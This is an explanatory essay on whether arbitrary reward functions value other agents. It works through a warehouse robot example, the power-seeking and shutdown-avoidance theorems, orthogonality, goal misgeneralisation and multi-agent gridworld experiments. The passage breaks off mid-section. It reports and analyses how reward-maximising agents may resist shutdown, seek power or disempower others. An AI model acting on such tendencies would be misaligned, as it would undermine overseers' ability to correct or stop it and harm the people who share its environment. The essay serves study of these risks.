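# Do arbitrary reward functions value the welfare of other agents?

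## What it means for a reward function to value another agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting in an environment and receiving a score for what it does. The reward function is the rule that assigns a score to each situation or action. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build systems that play Go and Dota 2, and to adjust large language models after they have learned from text. A reward function normally covers one task, and its designer need not mention the people, animals or other programs that may share the environment. Researchers in AI safety have asked whether an agent could come to value these others anyway, and the answer depends a good deal on what "value" means.

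A reward function values another agent if the number it returns goes up when that agent does better and everything else stays the same. "Values" is shorthand here, since a reward function is only a formula or a piece of code and doesn't literally value anything.

### A warehouse with two robots

In this example, a courier robot has to bring a parcel to a loading dock, and a second robot, the sorter, works in the same building. The *state* describes the situation at one moment: where the courier stands, whether it holds the parcel, and what the sorter is doing. At each step the courier takes an *action*, such as moving one square. The reward function returns 1 when the parcel reaches the dock and 0 at every other step. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training is a search for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

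Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. A *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, fixes how much less, and the *expected future reward* from a state s is then

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ],

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next, and E stands for the average over whatever chance brings. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, works this out for γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84. At γ = 0 the agent is completely short-sighted and only the immediate reward counts. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a planning horizon of roughly a hundred steps.

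Suppose the courier's 15-step route would wreck shelves that the sorter has just put in order, while a detour takes 17 steps. The courier's best policy is to take the short route, because it gains 0.02 and the reward function doesn't count the sorter's loss. Now suppose the reward function is the same, but the shelves are elsewhere and the sorter holds open a gate on the short route. If the sorter breaks down, the courier must take the detour. A working sorter is therefore worth 0.02 to the courier, and the best policy keeps it working as long as doing so reduces the courier's reward by less than that.

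In a very small warehouse, a programmer could store the policy as a table with one row per state, but realistic environments have far too many states. *Deep* reinforcement learning replaces the table with a many-layered neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it picks well-rewarded actions more often. The network also produces actions in states that never came up in training. Training never corrected those actions, so they depend on how the network generalises from the states it was trained on.

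### What "arbitrary" can mean

An arbitrary reward function is one chosen without regard to other agents' welfare. At least three different situations fit that description, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

The most abstract is a random draw. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives this idea an exact form. He works with utility functions, which assign each final outcome a number between 0 and 1, and calls one randomly generated if it comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

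- Swapping the numbers between outcomes never changes the probability, so no outcome has a head start.
- Every region of the space of possible functions has some chance of supplying the draw.
- Functions that give all outcomes the same number have probability zero, because a system with such a function has in effect no goals.

The conditions are meant to represent complete ignorance about an agent's goals. Claims about randomly drawn reward functions are claims about proportions, which researchers can settle by proof or by drawing many functions and counting. But companies don't choose reward functions at random, so these proportions describe the set of possible reward functions, and applying them to the systems people build requires a further argument.

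A reward function can also be arbitrary because its author was thinking about something else. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Alex Turner gave "Cross the room" and "Make me widgets" as examples of goals that don't mention breaking things or interfering with other agents. The courier's reward function is arbitrary in this sense. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a warning from Amodei and colleagues that an objective covering one aspect of the environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects", so that an agent might cause major disruption for a tiny advantage at its task. In the warehouse, that advantage was 0.02. The relevant evidence comes from particular environments in which researchers add a second agent, compute or train a good policy for the first, and observe what happens to the second. How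 often such problems arise will depend on which tasks people choose and where. These are far from a random sample, because people choose tasks they care about, often in places where other people live and work.

Finally, an agent may pick up a goal in training that nobody specified. Turner's thesis describes a scenario in which agents are rewarded for completing tasks but end up optimising other objectives that were only correlated with that reward during training. Such objectives might favour staying alive, gaining resources or forming coalitions with other AIs. He calls the scenario implausibly specific and offers it as an illustration. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* presents the more general claim that machine learning will usually produce systems with goals other than the ones they were trained for, as a step in an argument it then disputes. Only tests on trained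 systems can settle how often this happens and what the resulting goals look like. These goals need not resemble random draws. Training filters out whatever does badly, so an agent that always earned its reward alongside other agents could pick up a goal that involves them, whether to their benefit or harm.

### Welfare, options and continued operation

An agent might value several things in another agent, which the everyday word "caring" does not distinguish. The other agent's *welfare* is its expected future reward under its own reward function. Its *options* are the range of outcomes it could bring about. Its *continued operation* means only that it goes on existing and acting.

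Tarsney's framework makes the link between options and operation fairly precise. He represents an agent's options as the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it can reach by some strategy. On his simplest definition, an agent gains power when its new set contains everything in the old one and more. A destroyed agent's set contains only the result of doing nothing. A surviving agent could normally get that same result by doing nothing, so survival does not shrink the set, given some idealisation that Tarsney acknowledges, and will usually enlarge it.

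Welfare does not follow along so neatly. Consider a prisoner whom the guards keep alive in a cell. The prisoner's continued operation is secure and the options are few, and nothing follows yet about welfare. If the prisoner is a program whose reward function counts meals and nothing else, it may do very well in there. If instead its reward function returns −1 for every step of confinement, with γ = 0.99 and no prospect of release, its expected future reward is −1 / (1 − 0.99), or −100. Under the usual convention that no reward arrives after an agent stops, switching it off would raise its welfare from −100 to 0. A guard who valued only the prisoner's continued operation would keep it running regardless. (As an account of a human being's good this measure is obviously crude, but it is the one that the formal results need.)

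A system can keep another running without valuing its welfare. A factory may maintain a pump for decades, but the pump has no reward function and therefore no welfare in this sense. The courier that depends on the gate relates to the sorter in much the same way. It would lose nothing if someone permanently bolted the sorter to the gate, even though this would remove most of the sorter's options and perhaps its welfare. If one system prevents another's shutdown, that is therefore evidence that it values the other's continued operation, but we would need further observations to conclude that it values the other's welfare.

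### Terminal and instrumental value

A *terminal value* is something an agent values for its own sake, and an *instrumental value* is something it values as a means. (Philosophers often write "final" for "terminal".) The mathematics of reinforcement learning gives the distinction a definite place. For the best available policy, the expected future reward satisfies Bellman's equation,

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ],

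where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state that comes next. The sorter can matter to the courier through either part of the right-hand side. If R itself rises with the sorter's welfare, because the designer added an other-regarding term, the sorter's welfare has terminal value. If R ignores the sorter, the sorter can still affect which states come next and how much reward they lead to, and then it has instrumental value or, when it is in the way, instrumental disvalue.

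*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes the same distinction for an agent's own survival. A designer can build an artificial agent that places no terminal value on surviving, but under a fairly wide range of conditions the agent will still have reason to survive, because it can do more for its goals if it is around. Another agent's survival can also have instrumental value, but less reliably, because the other agent has to be useful and stay useful. Once the courier has carried its last parcel through the gate, the sorter has no more instrumental value to it. Instrumental value also depends on the planning horizon. For a courier with γ = 0, a partner whose help increases reward only three steps later has none.

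The boundary between means and ends is less firm than the equation implies. Bostrom points out that an agent may miss good deals if potential partners cannot trust it to honour its commitments, so it might make honouring them a terminal goal and let others verify the change. Concern that began as a means would then have become an end. This is a demanding condition, because the agent must be able to rewrite its own goals and show convincingly that it has done so.

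### The reward function and the learned objective

So far the courier has pursued exactly what its reward function measures. Textbooks often write as if this were always true, and for small problems certain algorithms provably find the best policy for the given reward function, provided that conditions such as trying every action hold. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that these conditions fail for realistic agents. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for putting away trash may develop habits of recognising and collecting trash without ever forming the goal of getting reward. A trained agent's *learned objective* is what its behaviour pursues, and this can differ from the reward function even when the agent scored perfectly in training.

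Turner gives the example of an agent that gets reward only for reaching a goal, which happens to be the only red object around. Training then selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for reaching the goal. He limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from trial and error without building a model for planning ahead. He expects the main lessons to hold more widely, but notes that he has not analysed what changes when training starts from a language model. Later experiments with deep reinforcement learning agents have demonstrated goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

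The same ambiguity affects any inference from kind behaviour to kind motives. Suppose an observer watches the courier steer carefully around the sorter in ten thousand deliveries. The reward function may include the sorter's welfare, or the courier may need the gate. Or collisions may have slowed the courier early in training, so the network learned to keep its distance from anything that moves. The courier would behave the same way in all three cases as long as the building stayed the same.

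To separate instrumental from terminal concern, an experimenter has to break the link between the sorter's usefulness and its fate. The experimenter could wedge the gate open permanently, move the shelves back onto the short route, and see whether the courier still takes the 17-step detour to spare them. A courier that spared the shelves only because it needed the gate will now drive through them. One that takes the detour gives up 0.02. Strong enough terminal concern would produce that choice, but so would a habit of keeping clear of the sorter's workplace. A further test would have to make the habit conflict with the sorter's interests, for instance by arranging for the sorter to do better when the courier comes close.

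### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom formulated in the same paper, holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any terminal goal. Great intelligence therefore does not by itself guarantee concern for other agents.

Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis concerns logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal might be hard in practice. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals *can* exist. Neither claim gives a probability that an agent will have a particular goal. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) illustrates the difference between possible and likely with a species that aims at its own extinction, which could exist but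 which natural selection would hardly produce. Bostrom also makes a claim about likelihood, that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, than one with human-like values. This claim could be false even if the orthogonality thesis is true. The thesis allows for an intelligent agent devoted to the welfare of every other agent, just as it allows for one devoted to counting sand.

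Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects that the thesis does not apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from the text they learn from. If he is right, we learn a good deal about which goals this kind of training tends to produce, but this does not refute the possibility claim. His more fundamental argument is that an intelligence without values to pick out what is relevant would face a combinatorial explosion of things to consider, and that no physical computer could evaluate a realistic utility function over all of them. But the courier's reward function fits on one line, and its network never has to list every consequence of a move. Heylighen could reply that nothing built like the courier will ever cope with the open world. Whether that is true depends on how general intelligence works, which nobody has settled.

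## How often a randomly drawn reward function favours another agent

A randomly drawn reward function for the courier could favour the sorter in two ways. It could include a term for the sorter's welfare, which would then have terminal value for the courier. The chance of this depends on how the function is drawn. Or the function could leave the sorter out, and the courier might still earn the most reward in a future where the sorter keeps running. How likely that is depends largely on the building.

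### The chance of a welfare term

A simple way to build a reward function is to list measurable features of a situation, give each a weight, and add them up:

R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + w_N f_N(s).

The features might include the number of parcels at the dock, the courier's battery charge and the sorter's welfare. The courier's reward rises when the sorter does well if the weight on the sorter's welfare is positive, and when the sorter does badly if it is negative.

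If each weight is drawn from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, such as a bell curve with mean zero, a weight of +0.3 is as likely as one of −0.3. Reward functions are therefore as likely to favour the sorter's welfare as to count against it. Almost none are indifferent, because a continuous distribution almost never produces exactly zero. But when a reward function has many terms, a single weight has little effect on which option the courier chooses. With 10,000 normally distributed weights and two options that differ by the same amount on every feature, a courier with a positive weight on the sorter's welfare will pick the option that is better for the sorter 50.3% of the time.

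Reward functions that people write tend to have only a few terms. If k of the N features, chosen at random, have nonzero weight, the probability that the sorter's welfare is among them is k/N. With 10 features out of 10,000, that is 0.1%. Half of the nonzero weights on the sorter's welfare are negative, so about one reward function in 2,000 favours the sorter, and the rest ignore its welfare or penalise it.

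These figures are only illustrations, and they depend heavily on how one counts features. A list of 10,000 might include a separate entry for the position of every object in the building. Someone who listed 100 broad quantities would get 10/100, or 10%. Overlap also matters. If 20 of the 10,000 features rise with the sorter's welfare (such as the charge in its battery or the shelves it has in order), the chance that at least one of them carries weight is about 2%. There is no mathematical basis for choosing one list as correct, but whichever list is used, a symmetric draw produces hostile reward functions as often as friendly ones.

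### Counting the futures in which the sorter runs

The other route is to draw a reward for each final outcome independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes the rewards independent and identically distributed (IID). Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest reward. If the courier can reach every outcome, and plans so far ahead that only the final outcome matters, the chance that it leaves the sorter running is the share of outcomes in which the sorter runs.

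Suppose the sorter opens the gates to three docks, and without it the courier can finish in only one place. Three of the four final outcomes include a working sorter, so the chance that a randomly drawn reward function favours keeping the sorter working is 75%. In a second building, the courier can turn the sorter's parts into new machinery. Three outcomes still include a working sorter, but six do not, so the chance drops to 3/9, or 33%. These numbers are made up for illustration. The reward function is drawn without regard to the sorter in both buildings, so the chances differ only because of what the courier can do with a dismantled sorter.

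The 75% is only the chance that the sorter keeps running, and its welfare could be terrible in all three of the outcomes where it does. As with features, the answer also depends on how the outcomes are described. If someone lists ten possible positions for the wreckage instead of one, the share falls from 3/4 to 3/13, or 23%.

### Why most reward functions keep options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a much more general result of this kind, which doesn't require IID rewards. They work with Markov decision processes, which are models with a finite set of states and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. An agent's options at a state are the patterns of future visits that its policies can produce from there, with later visits discounted by γ. They measure the instrumental value of a state s as

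POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ],

where V* is the expected future reward under the best policy and E averages over the possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer influence where it already is, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, a permanent shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can either stay put or move next door and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

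"Most reward functions" can be defined without relying on one favoured distribution. Rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way produces a collection called the function's *orbit*. A claim holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members satisfy it as satisfy the opposite. For example, suppose an agent can come to rest in four places, one of which is shutdown, and the places have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. There are 24 ways to arrange these rewards. Shutdown gets the 3 in six of them, and in the other 18 an agent that cares about its long-run average reward will settle somewhere else.

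The theorem compares two actions that lead into separate regions. One region contains a copy of the other if swapping states in pairs turns every option in the smaller region into an option in the larger. If it does, and the agent has no other way into either region, entering the larger one is optimal for most reward functions, whatever the discount factor. The proof shows that whenever a reward function makes the smaller region strictly better, the same swap of states yields another reward function in its orbit that makes the larger region strictly better. Within an orbit, the reward functions that favour the smaller region therefore never outnumber those that favour the larger.

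Exact copies of this kind are rare in realistic environments. A companion theorem therefore considers only agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, and compares the states and cycles in which they can end up. Shutdown is a single state that an agent cannot leave, so such agents tend to avoid it when they can reach other end states. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck at the "game over" screen, while a living player can reach thousands of other end states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score. If rewards are IID, rearranging them does not change their distribution, so the count of reward functions favouring each outcome becomes an ordinary comparison of probabilities.

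Turner and colleagues note that their theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and that irregular chance events can break the similarity between regions that the theorems require. An action with more POWER is also not always more likely to be optimal. In one of their small environments, the action with the higher POWER (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest.

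Whether this result carries over to the survival of another agent depends on the environment. The result is so lopsided because shutdown reduces an agent's own future to one state, and wrecking another machine doesn't automatically do that. The theorem about end states applies in the sorter's favour only if the outcomes with a working sorter contain a copy of the outcomes without one, as they plausibly do in the building with three docks. Where the scrap is useful, the outcomes without a working sorter may instead contain a copy of the outcomes with one. The same theorem then implies that wrecking the sorter is optimal for most reward functions.

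The closest case in the paper is a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, since breaking it closes off options and opens none. With the sorter in place of the vase, this gives it a reprieve of uncertain length, because an agent that keeps its options open today may use one of them tomorrow. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with long horizons will tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. They prove nothing about those agents' survival, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others. (Later gridworld experiments measured POWER with two agents present.)

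Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to how the theorems count states. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything outside, and the theorems imply that agents would tend to enter it. Its states could stand for harmless internal processes such as counting sheep. If agents would go there, their designers have an easy way to neutralise them. If agents would instead treat all the Dreamland states as roughly the same, the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, for shutdown as well as for Dreamland. The ten positions of the sorter's wreckage raise the same problem. A count of outcomes is informative only if the reward function could plausibly distinguish between them, which is already an assumption about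 the agent's goals.

### Decision-makers that are not optimal

No large trained network is perfectly optimal, so a theorem limited to optimal policies would barely apply to real systems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removes that limit. Its theorems require only that the decision-maker be *retargetable*, meaning that changing some parameter can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. One example in the paper takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. This rule does no planning or maximising, but swapping 1 with any other number redirects the choice, and five of the six settings lead to B. A rule that always picks A is not retargetable. For most parameter settings, retargetable decision-makers end up in the larger set of outcomes.

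Turner adds in his thesis that useful training processes are often retargetable, and that a greater proportion of parameter settings leads to power-seeking as the power at stake increases. This answers the objection that real agents are imperfect, but to predict what happens to the sorter, we still need to know whether the larger set of outcomes is the one with a working sorter. The theorem would also not apply to a training process that produced sorter-friendly couriers whatever task it started from, because that process would behave like the rule that always picks A.

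### Three strengths of convergence

Tarsney's three conditions on a randomly generated utility function are weaker than the IID assumption, because they allow the utilities of different outcomes to be correlated. Tarsney then considers a random agent, which maximises expected utility according to such a function, and gives it a choice between two situations. A ranking of situations can be convergent in three strengths:

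- *weakly*, if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the lower;
- *strictly*, if it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one;
- *absolutely*, if it chooses the higher-ranked one with probability 1.

The relevant condition must hold for every distribution that satisfies his requirements. Gaining options without losing any is strictly convergent. It is absolutely convergent if the new options extend the old ones in every direction, as extra money or energy might, because an agent with any preference can then do a little better. Such an agent will also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain these options. If one set of options merely contains a relabelled copy of the other, as in the theorems above, only weak convergence is certain.

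If a working sorter lets the courier do everything it could do without one, and more, a courier with a randomly drawn reward function is more likely than not to choose the situation with the sorter working. This condition is demanding because, as Tarsney points out, real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others. He also proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what a random agent will do in all such cases.

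His proof uses a pair of situations that fits the warehouse quite well. There are four possible outcomes. With the sorter working, the courier can rule out any one of them and gets each of the remaining three with probability 1/3. With the sorter's parts, it can raise any one outcome to probability 1/2 and gets each of the others with probability 1/6. A courier that is satisfied with every outcome except one should keep the sorter, because its expected utility is then 1, compared with 5/6 if it takes the parts. A courier that wants exactly one outcome should take the parts, which raises its expected utility from 1/3 to 1/2. We can't infer which type is more common from ignorance about an agent's goals, so in this case we can't infer whether the courier would keep the sorter or take its parts.

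Tarsney leaves open whether agents that seek power will also seek to disempower others. In his sense of power, several agents can have absolute power at once. His example is a group of friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking. He thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and refuse to defer, and he recommends a formal study of when that happens.

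### Even odds, with some biases

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* reaches a more sceptical conclusion from a similar setup. It imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, who has a desire for each possible world, meaning each complete way things could turn out. Her desires are random if every world has the same expected value for her, the distribution is symmetric around that value, and how much she likes some worlds is independent of how much she likes the others. In any one-off decision, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of two acts, such as wrecking the sorter or leaving it alone.

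With more acts to choose from, the probabilities can differ. Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards acts that allow more choices later and, in many simple cases, towards preserving her present desires. These biases don't guarantee her choice. When she can tell her acts' consequences apart and has n acts available, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being picked, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. For self-preservation in general, he finds no reason to expect better than even odds.

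Much of the apparent conflict with the results about avoiding shutdown comes from what each side compares. In online comments, Gallow compares any plan in which Sia survives with any other plan and finds each equally likely to be the better one. Likewise, in the building with three docks, each outcome with a working sorter has an even chance of being better than the single outcome without one. But the best of the four outcomes includes a working sorter 75% of the time, because three of the four include one. The bias towards later choices that Gallow describes is the same effect. If Sia can take one prize today or wait and choose from nine others tomorrow, nine of her ten possible plans begin with waiting.

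Tarsney and Gallow still disagree about how finely to describe outcomes. Tarsney's case for survival assumes that a living agent could do nothing and get the same outcome as a dead one. Gallow lets Sia care about how an outcome comes about. Dying and sitting idle are then different outcomes, so neither the living agent's set of options nor the dead one's contains the other. He also denies that a bias towards more choices protects anyone's life. If Sia can play Russian roulette repeatedly, and choosing safety ends the game, then playing leads to more possible choices, and a Sia with randomly drawn desires who sticks to her plans will probably pull the trigger.

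Of those who prove these results, only Gallow tests each one against the survival of other agents, in his case humans. A world without humans might be more predictable, but a plan to eliminate them depends on how they respond, which could leave more to chance than sparing them. Humans might end Sia's choices by shutting her down, but other deliberating agents tend to create decisions for her, and a future without them might contain few. Humans might alter her desires or help to fulfil them. Gallow concludes that the link to extinction is unclear in each case. He also distinguishes "more likely" from "likely". People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to name 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't name either. His treatment of extinction is informal, so it shows only that nobody has established which way the biases point, and they may not cancel out.

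### Trained systems are not random draws

The main objection to these calculations is that nobody builds AI systems by drawing goals at random. The researchers mostly agree. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Tarsney offers no argument that real AI goals are close to random. Gallow grants the assumption for the sake of argument, but allows that training Sia for a task might well make her want to do it. In his comments, he defends his distribution as the most natural one he could find for someone who claims to know nothing about her desires, and invites critics to propose a better one.

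Thorstad takes the objection furthest. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a value function that favours robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have grown up with it. Adding blackmail and murder as options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. He thinks the same holds for an AI with some capacity for moral learning and reasonably good training. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), he adds that an agent may have many goals, including human welfare, and that a catastrophe would greatly hinder many final goals. So even if survival is useful for one goal, that doesn't settle what the agent will do when all its goals count.

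This is a good reason not to treat 75% or one in 2,000 as a forecast about any particular system, but a weaker reason to expect kindness. Thorstad's upbringing taught him how to treat old ladies, and his argument works best for systems whose training covers the interests at stake. The courier's training rewards deliveries. If the sorter's welfare never affected that reward, training gave the courier no direct push towards valuing it, and replacing the random draw with a realistic account of training may lead us to expect indifference.

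The feature calculation can still show how much selection a designer or a training process has to supply. If one reward function in 2,000 has a positive weight on the sorter's welfare, then finding one takes about 11 bits of information, or the answers to 11 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. A designer who thinks of the sorter can supply this small amount by writing a single term, but otherwise the term will be there only if training happens to supply it.

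The outcome calculation has a more practical use, because it identifies something people can change without knowing the courier's goal. A warehouse owner who wants the sorter to survive many different couriers can make the sorter's parts worthless to them and its help necessary for many jobs. This shifts the count in the sorter's favour for any courier whose goals have nothing to do with the sorter, but it would not stop a courier whose reward function puts a large negative weight on the sorter's welfare.

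## Two agents with unrelated goals: the gridworld experiments

So far the sorter has held a gate open or had parts worth taking, but it has had no goals of its own for the courier to interfere with. Suppose it now has a reward function unrelated to the courier's. Situations that are good for one robot might then tend to be good for the other, bad for it, or neither. The theorems about randomly drawn reward functions don't settle which, because they describe one agent acting alone.

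*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) reports the most direct test, a set of computer experiments run at Gladstone AI, a company Harris co-founded. Harris and Suo extended POWER to two agents and measured it in gridworlds, small boards where an agent moves one cell at a time or stays put.

### An earlier version for games

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) first extended POWER to several agents, using game theory. It measures a player's POWER by the most that player could earn on average if everyone else kept their present strategies. Its main result is that POWER is scarce in constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total.

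In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. The first gets 1 if the coins match, and the second gets 1 if they differ. If both always show heads, the first player can get 1 by carrying on and the second can get 1 by switching to tails, so their POWERs add up to 2. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than 1/2 whatever it does, so the total is 1. The total can't fall any lower, because each player can at least keep what it is already getting, and those payoffs add up to 1. Bad play raises the total above 1 by leaving the players opportunities to do better, which good play removes.

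Players in a constant-sum game have directly opposed goals. The opposite extreme, according to a follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, is a game in which all players receive the same payoff. The post conjectures that the scarcity of POWER depends on how closely the players' goals agree. Unrelated goals fall between these extremes, so neither case shows what to expect from them. Turner later added a note to his own copy of Stavrianos's write-up, repeating his warning that trained agents do not optimise reward. This warning has little bearing on the gridworld experiments because of how they compute the agents' policies.

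### Training one agent against the other

Single-agent POWER uses the value of the best policy. With two agents, each agent's best policy depends on what the other does, and there may be several Nash equilibria, which are pairs of policies where neither agent would gain by changing its own policy alone. POWER could differ between these equilibria.

Harris and Suo get around this by training the agents in sequence. Agent H represents a human and Agent A a powerful AI. They assume that A learns so much faster than H that H seems to stand still while A learns. The procedure has five steps:

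1. Draw a pair of reward functions, R_H for the human and R_A for the AI.
2. Train H to do as well as possible on R_H while A moves at random. This gives H's policy, π_H.
3. Freeze π_H, and train A to do as well as possible on R_A in H's presence. This gives A's policy, π_A.
4. For every pair of starting positions, work out how much reward each agent can expect when π_H and π_A run together.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of reward functions and take the average.

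The two measures of POWER are

POWER_H(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V_H(s | γ, π_H, π_A) − R_H(s) ],

POWER_A(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V_A(s | γ, π_A, π_H) − R_A(s) ].

Here s is a joint state, meaning the positions of both agents, and γ is the discount factor. V_H is the future reward that H can expect from s when the agents follow the two policies, and V_A is the same for A. E averages over the pairs of reward functions. The subtracted reward and the fraction in front do the same work as in the single-agent formula. (The third post of the series prints R_A(s) in the first formula as well. This looks like a slip, and it makes no difference to the average, because both rewards average 1/2.)

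The agents are in different positions, even though their formulas look symmetrical. A's policy is the best possible reply to H's, but H's policy was the best reply to an AI that moved at random, and H cannot revise it once A starts pursuing a goal. Harris and Suo mean this to represent a human after a much faster learner has taken over their world. The setup is a poor model of the period in which people can still see what an AI is doing and respond.

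In early tests, Harris and Suo found that the results depended fairly strongly on A's starting policy, which in step 2 is to move at random. When A followed a fixed rule instead, H tended to end up with a policy that A could exploit more easily. They did not study this effect systematically.

Harris explains in the first post that value iteration, which involves no neural network, produced the policies. This method applies Bellman's equation to every state repeatedly until the values settle, then picks the best action in each state. The agents therefore pursue exactly what their reward functions measure, and there are no unfamiliar states in which a learned policy might go wrong. The experiments can show what the best policy for a given reward function does to another agent, but not what a trained network would do.

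### Nine cells

The smallest experiment uses a 3 × 3 board. The two agents can pass through each other and share a cell, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. Each agent's reward function assigns every joint state an independent random number between 0 and 1.

Harris and Suo first gave both agents the same reward function. The agents then receive the same reward at every step, so their POWERs are identical in every state and the correlation between them is 1. This follows mathematically and would hold on any board. Less obviously, H has more POWER when A is in the centre and H is in a corner (0.921) than when their positions are swapped (0.914). H therefore gains slightly more from A's freedom of movement than from its own, because A is the better optimiser and is working towards the same goal.

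That arrangement carries a risk that the gridworld leaves out, because A never fails or turns hostile. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis argue that training a team of agents only on task reward can concentrate power so heavily that one agent's failure or hostility ruins the result for everyone. They propose penalising the concentration directly.

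Next, Harris and Suo drew the two reward functions independently. The correlation between the agents' rewards was 0, but the correlation between their POWERs across the 81 states was about −0.5. Positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less, even though their goals were not opposed. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". For example, H had the most POWER when it stood in the centre and A stood in a corner, and H's POWER fell when A had more room to move.

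A's own POWER hardly changed with H's position, because A knew H's frozen policy and could plan around it almost perfectly wherever H stood. The negative correlation therefore comes mainly from A's position. When A moves to the centre, it gains options and H loses expected reward. A has little to gain from pushing H into a corner, and R_A does not reward A for H's losses as such.

### Where the conflict comes from

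The agents can walk through each other, but they still interfere with each other because each agent's reward depends on where *both* of them stand. When A moves one cell, H faces a completely new set of rewards, even if H stays where it is.

The effect appears even in a single step. Suppose that only the next reward matters and H can move to either of two cells. If A cannot move, H chooses between two joint states, each with a random reward between 0 and 1, and the better one is worth 2/3 on average. If A can also move to either of two cells, each of H's moves could lead to either of two joint states, and A picks between them according to its own, unrelated rewards. H can only choose the move with the better average, so its expected reward drops to about 0.62.

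Giving A a second cell to choose from lowers H's expected reward but raises A's from 1/2 to 2/3, because A knows where H will go and can choose the better of the two joint states. A's expected reward is the same whether H has one move available or two. Across all four combinations of one or two moves for each agent, the correlation between their expected rewards is about −0.17. These numbers are only an illustration, but they follow the same pattern as the experiment, and the pattern arises without any hostility or physical contact.

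The illustration also shows that the correlation depends heavily on how the rewards are drawn. Suppose each agent's reward depended only on its own cell. Since the agents can pass through each other, each agent's POWER would then depend only on its own position, and the correlation across all 81 combinations of positions would be exactly zero. Unrelated goals can therefore produce the −0.5 only if each agent's actions also affect something that the other's reward depends on.

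*The Axiom of Consent* (2026) makes a similar point about simulations in which agents have targets that agree or conflict to varying degrees. All the agents act on the same quantities in the main version, but each acts on a private copy in a control version. If the agents in the control learn independently, the agreement between their targets should therefore make no difference to how well they do.

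This limits what we can learn about the courier from the gridworld. An AI with randomly drawn rewards over joint states has strong, random preferences about where the human stands, whereas the courier's reward function counts only parcels and has no term for the sorter. If the robots worked in separate buildings, neither would affect the other's expected reward. They come into conflict only if they share something that both of their rewards depend on, such as a gate, a charging point or floor space. They probably do in a busy warehouse, and two agents powerful enough to rearrange much of the world would find it hard not to. But how much they share depends on the environment, and a great deal of sharing was built into these experiments from the start.

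### What it takes to cancel the conflict

The correlation between the agents' POWERs was 1 when their goals were identical and about −0.5 when their goals were unrelated. Harris and Suo found that it reached zero at a reward correlation of about 0.2.

Harris and Suo produced a reward correlation of β by giving A an exact copy of H's reward function with probability β and an unrelated one otherwise. At β = 0.2, one AI in five has exactly the human's goal, and the other four have unrelated goals. No AI in the mixture is partly aligned, so the 0.2 figure does not mean that an AI needs to share a fifth of a human's goals.

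Since POWER is an average over pairs of reward functions, the POWER of each agent in each state is then a weighted average of the two extreme cases:

POWER(β) = β · POWER(identical goals) + (1 − β) · POWER(independent goals).

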